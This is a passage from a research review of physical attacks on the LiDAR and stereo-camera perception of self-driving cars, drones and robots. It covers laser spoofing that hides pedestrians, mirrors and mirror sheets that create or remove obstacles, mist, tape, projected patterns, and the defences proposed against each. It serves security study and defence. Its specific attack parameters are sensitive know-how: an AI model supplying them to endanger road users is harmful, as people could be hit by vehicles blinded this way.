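Random timing ruins a chosen pattern but does little to stop removal, because the attacker does not need to control where the points go. The difference is clearest with the L515, which measures only up to 9 m, so most random distances probably fell outside its range and the points vanished. The team attributes the low figures for the OS1-32 to its unusual wavelength of 865 nm, for which they had no matching laser. That explanation is incomplete, since the L515 works at 860 nm and lost nearly all its points.

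The XT32 appears to send two pulses for each measurement and accept a return only if its two pulses have the same gap between them. A stream of false pulses matches that gap only by chance, which explains why so few points changed.

### How detectors respond to the altered scans

To test how these errors affect detection, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues applied them to a KITTI scene with a car injected at 15 distances between 0 and 14 m. They counted an injection as successful if any detected box overlapped the injected car at all, a criterion that favours the attacker. Without random timing, PointPillars trained on KITTI detected the false car every time. The rate fell to 2% with the Helios's timing randomisation but was 60% with the Leddar Pixell's, which is much larger, so more randomness did not always give more protection.

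The training data mattered at least as much as the sensor. PointPillars trained on nuScenes detected the false car in every case, however random the timing, while the version trained by Apollo detected it in 10% of cases on average. The nuScenes version can detect a car from as few as ten points, so it is easy to make it detect a false car and hard to hide a real one from it. The Apollo version has the opposite weakness. Retraining a detector to resist one attack could therefore make the other easier.

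Coded pulses had an equally uneven effect, hindering removal far more than injection. Limiting the attacker to 100 random points of the false car lowered the success rate of injection by only 3% on average, because 100 points are enough for most detectors. The XT32's coding lowered the success rate of removal by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16. A car counted as hidden only if no reported box touched it, a stricter criterion than that of Tu and colleagues, who counted any overlap below 0.7.

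The team then tested removal in simulated driving with Apollo, as the car approached a stationary saloon at 40 km/h. If the attack began 18 m or more before the saloon, the car hit it in all ten runs with each of the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. If the attack began at 10 m, there was one collision in 30 runs, presumably because the car was already braking. With the XT32, there were no collisions in 70 runs across all starting distances, although the detector missed the saloon in some scans. Apollo tracks objects over time, so a brief gap in detection is not enough to cause a collision.

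### The cost of protecting the sensor

Stronger coding would need more pulses per measurement, but eye-safety rules limit the total light. If a LiDAR divides its energy among $N$ pulses, each carries $1/N$ of it and the range shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so sending four pulses instead of one halves the range. Random timing needs no extra light, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs.

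Several of these ideas are as old as the attacks. Petit and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a LiDAR should vary its firing intervals, or occasionally skip a pulse and keep listening, since a return signal when no pulse was sent would reveal an attacker. They also suggested measuring each direction several times and discarding inconsistent distances, but taking four measurements would reduce a sensor's scan rate from 50 Hz to 12.5 Hz. Shortening the listening period gives an attacker less time to respond, but halving it would halve the ibeo's range to 100 m.

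Pulse coding later proved unreliable as a defence. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reasoned that denser false pulses would match the code more often, but that heat in the laser limited their density. They therefore fired only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, and let the laser cool for the rest of each rotation. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the sensor is pointing.

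Indoors, the method removed 96% of the XT32's points in a 20° sector and all the points of the Hesai AT128, another coded sensor. Continuous high-frequency removal had removed at most about 20% on either. Widening the sector to 60° reduced the XT32's rate to 38%, because the laser had less time to cool. Outdoors, Apollo's detector missed a real car 12 m from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds. The lack of collisions in the simulated runs with the XT32 therefore applies only to the older attack.

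### Aiming at a moving car

An attacker doesn't need to disguise an infrared laser beam, because people cannot see it, but does have to keep it on a small, moving sensor. At 100 m, an aiming error of one degree puts the beam 1.7 m off target. Sara Rampazzi, who worked on the physical removal attack, said in Laser Focus World's *LiDAR sensors have fixable security vulnerability* that one of the challenges was aiming at a moving vehicle while keeping the false reflections stable.

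Earlier systems looked for the LiDAR in ordinary camera images. When Sato, Suzuki and colleagues repeated this, the camera software found the sensor at 5 m but never at 10 m, where it was too small in the picture. They looked instead for the infrared light that a LiDAR must emit to work, which reveals its position day and night. This method found three different LiDAR models in at least 90% of attempts at every distance up to 20 m indoors, and the team later tracked a car from 110 m.

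In a synchronised attack, the attacker also has to detect the LiDAR's pulses, which becomes harder with distance. Petit and colleagues estimated that neighbouring pulses are about 1.5 m apart at 100 m, while their light detector was 5 mm across. The attacker needs a clear line of sight, so a passing lorry can interrupt the attack. How much an interruption matters depends on the goal. A false wall that appears for a few scans may be enough to make a car brake hard, whereas hiding a pedestrian only works if the attack succeeds in scan after scan.

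Sato, Suzuki and colleagues ran their road tests on a rented private track. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane, and the laser was 10 m beyond the pedestrian. They made four runs at each of six speeds. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian under attack at 60 km/h and how often it did so without an attack. The Livox Horizon uses random timing and the AT128 uses coded pulses.

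| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

With the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 m away. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 m, plus the distance travelled during the reaction time, so a car that detects the pedestrian only then cannot stop in time. Speed did not weaken the attack, but braking distance grows with the square of speed and is only about 5 m at 30 km/h. At that speed the detector still missed the pedestrian in 67% of scans within 10 m, though detections in the remaining third might be enough for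 the car to stop in time.

The evidence for the coded sensor is weaker than it appears from the success rates alone. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the attack had no measurable effect there. The team attributes the drop to their receiver sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's pulses. That explanation is puzzling because the pulses are furthest apart at long range, where the attack worked best.

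All these percentages rest on few scans. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so at ten scans a second, four runs yield about 24 scans for each distance band. A figure of 96% means that the detector missed the pedestrian in all but one of those scans. The team began measuring success at 70 m, when the car had reached 60 km/h, so 110 m is only the distance from which they started the attack.

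Injecting false objects also worked on a moving car, though only against the VLP-32c with its fixed schedule. At 60 km/h, the laser injected a false wall averaging 1,016 points when the car was 20 to 30 m from it, and 248 points at 50 to 60 m.

A human drove in all of these runs. To test the attack on a self-driving vehicle, the team used a small one with a VLP-32c and the open-source driving software Autoware. Without an attack, it stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, at 5 km/h, it drove into the mock car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed stopped until the attack ended. The team has not shown the attack against driving software at the higher speeds or on the newer sensors used in the human-driven runs.

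### Spoofing research in 2026

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacks a different target, the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots and vehicles estimate their movement by matching each LiDAR scan with earlier ones. Spoofing often fails to disturb this matching in streets and buildings with many distinctive features, probably because the real points outweigh the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* coordinates the shape and movement of the false points so that the matching process follows them, and reports higher success rates in cities and indoors. Its proposed defence compares the estimated movement with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which laser light does not affect.

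Other work reduces the area the laser has to cover. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) divides the view of a car into narrow vertical slices and calculates which ones a detector relies on most. Disturbing the 30 most important slices reduced PointPillars' detection rate for cars to zero, whereas random selection required 50. A smaller target would give a laser more time to cool. The experiments altered recorded data from KITTI and nuScenes, so the reduction in target area on a real sensor is unknown.

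Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect software to detect high-frequency removal easily, because the attack turns part of the scan into scattered noise that hardly ever occurs naturally. But detecting the attack does not restore a pedestrian it has removed from the scan. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the attacked point cloud as nearly random, with no structure left from which to recover the scene. It proposes reconstructing the point cloud from the full record of light arriving at the receiver, from which the sensor normally extracts only one distance per ray.

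### Lasers compared with objects

The road tests partly address Cheng and colleagues' doubt that spoofing works reliably outside controlled conditions. They used a fast-moving car, long distances and sensors with protective features, whereas earlier physical tests had reached no more than 15 m and 5 km/h. But the conditions were still controlled, because the road was straight and flat, the team knew the height of the LiDAR, and no other traffic blocked the beam. Neither team could test the sensors on Waymo's robotaxis, which are not on sale.

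Physical evidence for adversarial objects is more limited, since the best result covers only 12 m of motion. Laser attacks have performed better in demonstrations against a moving car.

Adversarial objects cost less and take less skill to make than a laser system. Zhu and colleagues cut theirs from cheap sheet material, while the laser system and its supporting equipment cost about $13,700, half of it for one laboratory instrument, and took specialists in optics and electronics to build. An object also needs no operator and affects every suitable LiDAR that approaches it, but it hides only the car that carries it. A laser can hide a pedestrian or someone else's car, and the attacker can switch it off and take it away. The beam is invisible but hazardous, and people near it in the road tests wore protective goggles. The laser device stands in plain view at the roadside, and neither team tested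 whether passers-by would find it suspicious.

Xu and colleagues note that a laser and a well-placed object can produce the same false points, so an attack shown with one may be possible with the other. Random timing and coded pulses help a LiDAR reject light it did not send, but they do not help against an object such as a couch on a roof, which reflects the LiDAR's own pulses with the right code and timing.

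## Ordinary-looking objects and materials that mislead LiDAR

People nearby can see an adversarial object, so it has to look as though it belongs there to avoid suspicion. This requirement made objects on car roofs less effective, since even the best piece of furniture hid fewer cars than a free-form lump did. Other attacks need no specially designed shape and depend instead on where an ordinary object is placed or how a material reflects the LiDAR's light.

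### How to measure inconspicuousness

People tend to accept a familiar kind of object in a place where they expect it, but the longer it stays, the more of them have a chance to question it. If each passer-by becomes suspicious with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that none of $n$ people does is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance that nobody has questioned the object is 74% after 30 people but only 5% after 300, so it might last through a quiet night but probably not a busy morning. In practice $p$ varies from person to person, and someone who lives on the street is much more likely to question a new object than a visitor is.

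To estimate $p$, researchers could film a street with the adversarial object in it, and again with an ordinary object of the same kind in the same place. Each participant would watch one version while doing something else, such as judging when to cross, and then say whether anything had looked out of place. Let $H$ be the share who name the adversarial object and $F$ the share who name the ordinary one. A standard measure from research on perception is

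$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If 30% name the adversarial object and 20% the ordinary one, $d'$ is 0.32, so people can barely tell them apart. With 90% and 20% it is 2.1. The result needs both $d'$ and $H$, because an adversarial couch may be no more suspicious than an ordinary couch in the same place while both attract stares.

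The studies that asked people to judge altered point clouds showed them plots of the data, so the results cannot be used to estimate $H$ or $p$ for an object in a street.

### Choosing positions instead of shapes

In 2021, Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, set out to hide a car without designing an object at all. A detector recognises a car from where its points lie, so a few extra points near the car's outline can distort the shape enough to make the detector miss it. The team looked for the smallest set of locations $X$ at which added points would have this effect:

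$$\min |X| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{y \in Y(X)} C(y) < C_t.$$

Here $Y(X)$ contains the boxes that the detector still places on the car after the attacker adds points near every location in $X$. $C(y)$ is the confidence of a box, and $C_t$ is the threshold below which the detector discards it. The search first finds a large set of locations that together lower the confidence, then scores each location by its own effect and keeps the few with the largest effect. At each location it adds a random cluster of one or more points, so the result should not depend on the shape of the object that later hovers or stands there.

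The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's internals, but has to query it many times and scan the target car from various directions with a similar LiDAR. The attack succeeded in 93% of cases on a public dataset. In a real test with two commercial drones, it hid the car ahead from a moving vehicle's LiDAR with a success rate of 88.5%. Zhu, Miao and colleagues also report that the attack tolerates different object sizes and errors in placement, which drones would cause by drifting in the wind.

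The drones were standard products, so the effect comes from their position. Xiang and colleagues had already surrounded digital objects with miniature aeroplanes in 2018, but they also optimised the aeroplanes' shapes.

Zhu, Miao and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because the drones hover for only a few seconds and then fly away. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but drones are noisy and, though familiar objects, very unusual at the edges of a car. Traffic signs and advertising boards, which the team suggests as alternatives, would look more natural. The attacker can use almost any object, but it has to be at particular locations around the target car, so a fixed sign would work only while the car happened to be beside it.

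### Pedestrians carrying everyday things

*OBJVanish* tries to hide pedestrians, and first measures which changes to a person make detection harder. In the CARLA driving simulator, the team masked parts of a pedestrian model, altered its reflected intensity, or combined it with objects such as boxes and umbrellas. They did the masking in two ways, which they call changes of topology and connectivity. The table gives the share of pedestrians detected in one of three simulated scenes.

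| Change | PointRCNN | IA-SSD | SAFDNet | VoxelNeXt | HEDNet | PDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 83.1% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Topology | 52.1% | 23.4% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| Connectivity | 82.4% | 70.8% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 67.0% |
| Intensity | 73.6% | 72.9% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 75.7% | 69.5% |
| Added objects | 37.6% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 21.1% |

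Changing the topology badly affected the two detectors that work on raw points but hardly affected the other four. Adding objects affected all six, and in the other two scenes the detection rate with objects fell as low as 9.9%. A detection counted only if its IoU with the pedestrian's true box was above 0.5, so, as with the canoe on the car roof, some of these failures may come from a box drawn around both the person and the object.

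The attack then searches for the most effective description of a person. Each description combines one of seven verbs, one of 13 objects and one of eight poses, which gives 728 combinations, such as a person pushing a wheelchair in front of the body. A generative model turns the description into a 3D shape, a program inserts the shape into a LiDAR scan, and the search adjusts the mix of words to lower the detector's confidence. Printing a person-sized shape would be expensive, so the team limited the search to objects they owned and arranged those to resemble the generated shape.

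In the physical test, a person carried the objects towards a stationary car with a 128-beam LiDAR. The attack counted as successful if the detector reported no box on the person or only one with an IoU below 0.1, a demanding criterion. Success rates for the six detectors ranged from 82% to 91% with 128 beams and from 91% to 96% with a 32-beam setting. The results do not include a rate for the same person empty-handed. In the simulated scene above, the detectors missed 9% to 19% of pedestrians who carried nothing, so the objects probably account for most, but not necessarily all, of the physical effect.

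Combinations chosen at random succeeded 71% of the time on average across the detectors, compared with 88% for the optimised ones. The attack works mostly because a person carrying a large object no longer has the outline of a person. If the figure holds outside these tests, anyone carrying a large object, such as a cello, is at risk even without an attacker. The attack endangers the person carrying the object, so an attacker would have to take that risk personally or persuade someone else to take it.

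*OBJVanish* describes its objects as stealthier than optimised meshes. Five people took part in the physical experiments, but they acted as pedestrians and did not judge how suspicious anything looked. The 13 objects include a swimming ring and a teddy bear, which are familiar but would look ordinary only in certain places. A person carrying a guitar case in the optimised pose might have a $d'$ close to zero when compared with someone carrying it normally, depending on the pose.

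### Upright mirrors

A mirror exploits optics. Most surfaces scatter a laser pulse in many directions, so some of the light returns to the LiDAR. A mirror sends nearly all of it in one direction. If the reflected pulse then hits another surface, some light can travel back along the same path, and the LiDAR, which assumes that light travels in a straight line, records a point at

$$r = d_{LM} + d_{MS}$$

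in the direction of the mirror. Here $d_{LM}$ is the distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and $d_{MS}$ the distance from the mirror to the other surface. With a mirror 6 m away and a wall 5 m from the mirror, the false point appears 11 m away, behind the mirror.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to hide a real object from LiDAR and to create a false one. They hid a 50 cm traffic cone 4 m from a stationary car by standing a 60 by 40 cm mirror in front of it. The mirror reflected the LiDAR beams onto the road, and the driving software Autoware marked the place as free space. An ordinary board would also have blocked the cone, but the board itself would have appeared as an obstacle.

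The illusion is convincing because a beam from a roof-mounted LiDAR keeps the same downward slope after hitting an upright mirror. On flat ground, it travels exactly as far before reaching the road as it would with no mirror or cone in the way, so the LiDAR records a point where the road behind the mirror would be. The cone disappeared at all four mirror angles tested, from 0° to 45°.

To create a false object, the team fixed mirror tiles to an upright board at the corner of a junction and drove a car with a 128-beam LiDAR towards it at 8 km/h. Two tiles, each 30 cm square, made Autoware report an object of unknown type. Four tiles made it report a car with 65% confidence, and six raised the confidence to 74%. When Autoware controlled the car, the car stopped for the false object created by six tiles. The mirrors cost about $60, less than a hundredth of the price of the laser system used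 in the road tests of spoofing.

In the two-tile case, Autoware treated the object as an obstacle even though it could not classify it. Software that does this might also stop for a pedestrian carrying a box after the detector has failed, because the LiDAR still records points on the pedestrian. The removed cone is more dangerous in this respect, because the scan contains no points from it.

Yahia and colleagues propose hiding mirrors in a construction sign, on a utility box or in roadside art. They claim that such attacks are stealthy, but they tested the mirror tiles on a white board in a car park. Drivers are used to seeing mirrors at blind junctions, which would help an attacker, but those mirrors are usually curved and high up. This attack uses flat mirrors within reach of the LiDAR's beams.

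### A mirror sheet on the road

A mirror laid flat on the road reflects LiDAR beams forward and upward, so little light returns to the sensor and the scan contains a gap in the road surface. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents an attack called Shadow Hack that makes a detector mistake such a gap for a car.

The mistake comes from the training data. A real car blocks the beams and leaves an area without points behind it. In KITTI, annotators drew boxes around cars that the LiDAR had barely recorded. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no points and 2,820 have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to treat an empty area of the right size as evidence of a car.

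The team simulated trapezoids of different sizes to find one that would work over a range of distances. They chose one 5 m long, 1.4 m wide at one end and 1.6 m at the other, with an area of 7.5 m², about the same as a car's footprint. In simulation, PointPillars reported a false car on nearly every scan between 11 and 21 m, and SECOND-IoU, a version of the voxel-based detector SECOND, did so between 8 and 23 m. PointRCNN, which builds its boxes from individual points, never reported one.

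For the physical test, Kobayashi and colleagues laid a mirror sheet on a road and used a stationary LiDAR to record 50 scans at each of five distances.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The simulation had predicted success at 20 m for both detectors, and at 15 m for SECOND-IoU. The team attributes the difference to noise in the real measurements. The detectors accepted any box with a confidence above the default threshold of 0.1, so a higher threshold might have removed some of the false cars.

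The attack also depended on the training data. It failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and on Lyft, whose annotators labelled only objects with LiDAR points. When the team removed KITTI's labels for cars without points, the attack became much less effective on that dataset too. The false boxes are also easy to filter, because they contain hardly any points above road level. A simple check for this rejected all 111 false detections the team tested and barely affected the accuracy of ordinary detection.

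The effect depends on the material's reflectance, and few materials are suitable. Mirror sheets removed at least 96% of points on average with each of five LiDARs. Infrared-absorbing cloth, which an attacker might prefer because it is not shiny, removed 99.5% of points with the VLP-16 but less than 10% at most distances with three of the other sensors.

Kobayashi and colleagues say the sheet can look like a puddle from a distance, and support this with a photograph. This is plausible for a driver who glances at it from 50 m away. From closer up, its four straight edges might well look suspicious, especially in dry weather. Rain would make the puddle more believable, but water drops on the sheet weaken the attack. The sheet may stay in place for hours, because the attacker does not have to be present and cars can drive over it. That makes the $(1-p)^n$ calculation less favourable to the attacker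 than it is for drones that leave after a few seconds.

### Mist, smoke and tape

Water mist has no fixed shape for an attacker to optimise. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, sprayed it between a car and a 32-beam LiDAR 10 m away. The mist reduced the number of points returned from the front of the car from 757 to between 274 and 325, a loss of 57% to 64%. Higher water pressure and mist closer to the car each removed more points.

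The team then trained a generative model on the recordings and used it to add artificial mist and smoke to cars in KITTI and nuScenes. They counted an attack as successful if a detector no longer found a car it had found before. Across 12 detectors, the success rates were 83% to 95% with mist and 76% to 93% with smoke. The mist and smoke hide the car by blocking some beams and reflecting others from in front of it.

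These rates depend on how dense the artificial mist is and where it lies, so they are weaker evidence than the loss of points the team recorded in the factory building. Mist covering both visible sides of the car hid it from TED, one KITTI detector, in 87% of cases, while mist covering only the front or rear hid it in 55%. Reducing one of the two density settings to a quarter lowered the 87% rate to 73%. Zheng and colleagues do not show which settings correspond to the mist they sprayed.

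Mist can be ordinary, since street-cleaning vehicles produce spray and steam rises from drains in winter. Smoke beside a car is also familiar, but it might lead people to call the fire brigade. A cloud that stays on both sides of a moving car would be harder to explain than one that drifts across a junction.

An attacker can also alter a sensor's view of the entire scene by putting material on the sensor. In August 2026, a team from Munich presented *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at VehicleSec, a symposium on vehicle security. According to *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026), the attacker puts a specific tape over a LiDAR or camera. The attack relies on optics at the sensor rather than on anything in the street, so it travels with the vehicle. It also requires the attacker to touch the vehicle, unlike all the other attacks with objects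 or materials.

Laskov suggests that owners rarely check their sensors for tape, but that depends on who looks after the vehicle. A private owner might not notice the tape for weeks, while a robotaxi company that cleans its sensors every day would probably find it by the next morning.

### What an ordinary appearance costs

The drones and the mirrors show that a physical attack can work through an object's position or material, without a strange shape. This undermines the claim that any realisable attack must look odd. But the requirement to look ordinary still excludes many of the most effective arrangements.

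In a separate simulation, *OBJVanish* covered different parts of pedestrians with plain cubes. Covering the torso hid 80% of pedestrians on average and covering the feet hid 78%, but covering the head hid only 52%. People usually hold an umbrella above the head, where it covers neither the torso nor the feet. Holding an open umbrella in front of the legs should work better, but it would look odd. The attacker could instead use a large box, which people do carry in front of the torso, so how conspicuous the attack is again depends on the choice of object.

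Shrinking the mirror sheet from a car-sized puddle to a small one would also make the attack less reliable, because sheets shorter than 5 m succeeded less often in preliminary tests.

Several of the attacks also work only from certain angles or distances. Turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two, which moves it 35 cm at a distance of 10 m. Yahia and colleagues found that a mirror at 30° produced a phantom only when the car was within a few metres, while one at 60° produced it well before the turn. A formula they fitted to their measurements implies that turning the mirror from 30° to 60° leaves about a seventh as many false points, even at the best distance for each angle, so the phantom that appears earlier is also sparser. In simulation, about 25 points were still enough to cause an emergency stop, and the car behind then hit the stopped car.

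In physical tests, the mirror sheet's effective range against PointPillars started somewhere between 5 and 10 m and ended somewhere between 15 and 20 m. At 50 km/h, a car crosses that range in 0.4 to 1.1 seconds, or roughly 4 to 11 scans. A false car might cause hard braking in that time, but software that waits for an object to persist could ignore it. The spacing of the scan lines on the road also matters. In simulation with a 128-beam LiDAR, the sheet worked at 4 to 12 m and at 21 to 30 m, but failed at 14 to 18 m, where the lines were closer together.

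Mist was much less effective against TED when Zheng and colleagues rotated the cloud. With mist on one side of the car, the success rate fell from 56% with no rotation to 32% with a 40° rotation to the right. The pedestrian attack also depended on direction. It succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases when the person walked towards the car and in 72% to 83% when the person walked across its path, as people normally do when crossing a road.

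## Attacks on the depth cameras of cars, drones and robots

A LiDAR measures distance by timing returning light, whereas a stereo camera matches points between two images. A flat pattern that the software matches wrongly can therefore change the measured position of a wall without any change to its shape. The attacker does not need a specially shaped object, and so avoids most of the difficulties of manufacturing one.

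### What a wrong match does to the distance

A stereo camera calculates depth as the focal length times the baseline (the distance between its lenses) divided by the disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a baseline of 12 cm, an object 10 m away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the software matches a feature to one 4 pixels from the correct match, the disparity becomes 4.4 or 12.4 pixels, and the object appears to be 19.1 m or 6.8 m away.

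In general, a mismatch of $e$ pixels changes the depth by

$$z' - z = \frac{fB}{d+e} - \frac{fB}{d} = -\frac{z^2 e}{fB + z e},$$

where the last step replaces $d$ with $fB/z$. When the mismatch is small compared with the disparity, the term $ze$ hardly matters, which leaves the same growth with the square of the distance as for ordinary matching noise. With larger mismatches, the error is much bigger in the far direction than in the near one. The table shows the effect of a 4-pixel mismatch with the same camera.

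| True distance | Disparity | Apparent distance, 4 pixels too few | Apparent distance, 4 pixels too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 42 pixels | 2.2 m | 1.8 m |
| 5 m | 16.8 pixels | 6.6 m | 4.0 m |
| 10 m | 8.4 pixels | 19.1 m | 6.8 m |
| 20 m | 4.2 pixels | 420 m | 10.2 m |

A mismatch that shifts the measured depth of a nearby object by 20 cm can make a distant one disappear into the background of the depth map. But a pattern covers fewer pixels at long range. A board 1 m wide spans 350 pixels at 2 m but only 35 at 20 m.

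### Stripes, fences and the pixel grid

Repetition is an easy way to cause a mismatch. Suppose a fence 10 m from the same camera has upright bars whose centres are 8 cm apart. The bars look alike, so the software may pair a bar in the left image with its neighbour in the right one. If the spacing is $s$, a match that is off by one bar gives

$$z' = z\,\frac{B}{B \pm s},$$

which puts the fence at 6 m or 30 m. The focal length cancels out, and the ratio of false to true distance is the same however far away the fence is.

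To choose between these answers, the software tries a range of shifts, scores how similar the two images look at each one, and keeps the best. On a perfectly regular fence, shifts of 2.8, 8.4 and 14 pixels should all fit equally well. But a simple algorithm tries only whole pixels, and 14 fits better than 8, which is 0.4 pixels from the true shift. It therefore reports the fence at 6 m. If the fence were 10.5 m away, the true shift would be exactly 8 pixels and the algorithm would choose it.

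Calibration can also affect the match. Before matching, the software warps both images so that the same feature lies on the same row in each. This interpolates between pixels, which can shift or blur the bars by a fraction of a pixel, enough to change the result.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of stereo cameras to pixel sampling and calibration. The error arises partly in the images, before any neural network processes them, so it can affect both old and new matching methods. The team found it in two classical algorithms (BM and SGBM) and found a similar weakness in three deep-learning models (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch). They also tested SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR. The attack patterns were simple and repetitive, and the attacker did not have to optimise them against a model.

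The team also tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer than it was. Because errors grow quickly with distance, these maximums are a poor guide to the effect on nearby obstacles; an obstacle that appears 12 m closer, for example, must be more than 12 m away.

In a driving test with real equipment, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of the vehicle too close, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They also showed in the CARLA simulator that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which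 a car covers 5.6 m in half a second. The road test is good evidence for false braking, but it did not demonstrate a collision caused by an obstacle that seems too far away, which would be more serious.

The pattern is plainly visible, so whether the attack escapes notice depends on whether the pattern looks ordinary, as stripes and checks often do. Sara Rampazzi, who leads the research, says such errors "can also happen naturally", for example at a striped fence, and according to the university, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough to cause them. A checkerboard of light on the back of a car looks less ordinary than a striped fence, and the team has not reported asking people how they interpreted it.

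Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores instead. When the camera views the fence, several shifts score almost equally well, a sign that the best match may be wrong. Their change to classical algorithms stops the software from selecting an incorrect depth when it recognises a repeated pattern. They also altered neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. If a defence only discards doubtful depths, the fence becomes a gap in the depth image, and a vehicle is safe only if its planner treats the gap as a possible obstacle.

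### Printed textures and painted scenes

Attacks on stereo cameras also weaken when they move from recorded images to the street. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes earlier research on them as mostly digital and white-box. Patches that repeated an optimised texture worked well in digital images but poorly when printed. Leaving regular gaps between the copies, to form a grid, made the patches much more effective. A better layout similarly recovered much of the effectiveness lost in the physical world for the flat-faced ornaments that Zhu and colleagues designed for LiDAR.

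Paintings that create an illusion of depth, such as a tunnel painted on a flat wall, can fool stereo models even though the paint has the same disparity as the wall. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes containing such illusions and found that they fooled depth models using one view, two views or many. A plausible reason is that a trained stereo model also uses what it has learned about how scenes usually look, particularly where the matching is uncertain. If so, the weakness comes from the model's training rather than from stereo geometry.

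Kawaoka, Ebine and Mori (2024), in *Evaluation of the effect of optical illusion images on drone collision avoidance*, tested such illusions on stereo depth estimation, both in simulation and with a commercial stereo camera. In a flight simulator, the resulting errors affected the drone's collision avoidance and created a risk that it would hit an obstacle. Although people will notice a large painting, it can avoid suspicion where they expect murals, because few would guess that its target is a drone.

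### Light shone into the camera

An attacker can also use light to put false features into the two images. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used two projectors side by side. Glare from a different projector dominates each image, and the software matches the two glares as if they came from one object. When the projectors are arranged to create a near obstacle, its distance follows the fence formula, with the gap between the projectors in place of the spacing of the bars. Projectors 1 m apart and 4 m from a camera with a 12 cm baseline should produce an obstacle 43 cm from the camera. Strong light also bounces inside the lens and leaves a green spot in each image, and the software can mismatch these spots in the same way.

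The attacker needs no access to the camera's images or software. Zhou and colleagues tested two stereo cameras, the ZED and the RealSense D415, and a commercial drone, the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2. They counted an attack on the drone as successful if the drone reported an obstacle less than 6 m away, the distance at which it starts to react. At the projectors' standard brightness, attacks succeeded from up to 13 m away at night and 7 m by day. The paper's summary gives longer ranges, 15 m and 8 m, but at 15 m the false obstacle appeared 16 m from the drone, too far to make it stop.

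In one test, the attack made a drone stop mid-flight in front of an obstacle that did not exist, although the pilot kept pushing the throttle forward. In another, two bright torches about 7 m away made the drone drift off course while it was following a moving subject. The attack also worked in snow, rain and wind. However, the drone flew at 1 m/s and only 2 to 3 m above the ground, and the team acknowledges that higher speed or altitude can make the attack fail.

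Daylight also limits the attack. The daytime tests were done at 4,000 lux, which is typical of an overcast day, while direct sunshine can reach around 100,000 lux. In brighter surroundings the camera shortens its exposure, the background becomes clearer and the false features fade. Zhou and colleagues say that the beams are hard to notice by day and visible at night, so the attack has its longest range when people are most likely to see it. This conflict between effectiveness and imperceptibility comes from ambient light, not from limits on what an attacker can manufacture.

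The false obstacle persisted even when the D415 projected an infrared pattern to help its matching. The team suspects that the strong light washed out the pattern. They expect that combining the stereo camera with LiDAR might defeat the attack, but they did not test this combination.

Guo and Tan (2025), in *Rolling in the Deep*, propose a version of the attack in which people see only steady light. Many camera sensors record an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice is bright during some rows and dark during others. This leaves stripes across the lit surface in the image. The light comes from a panel in the scene, so the attacker doesn't have to aim at a moving drone.

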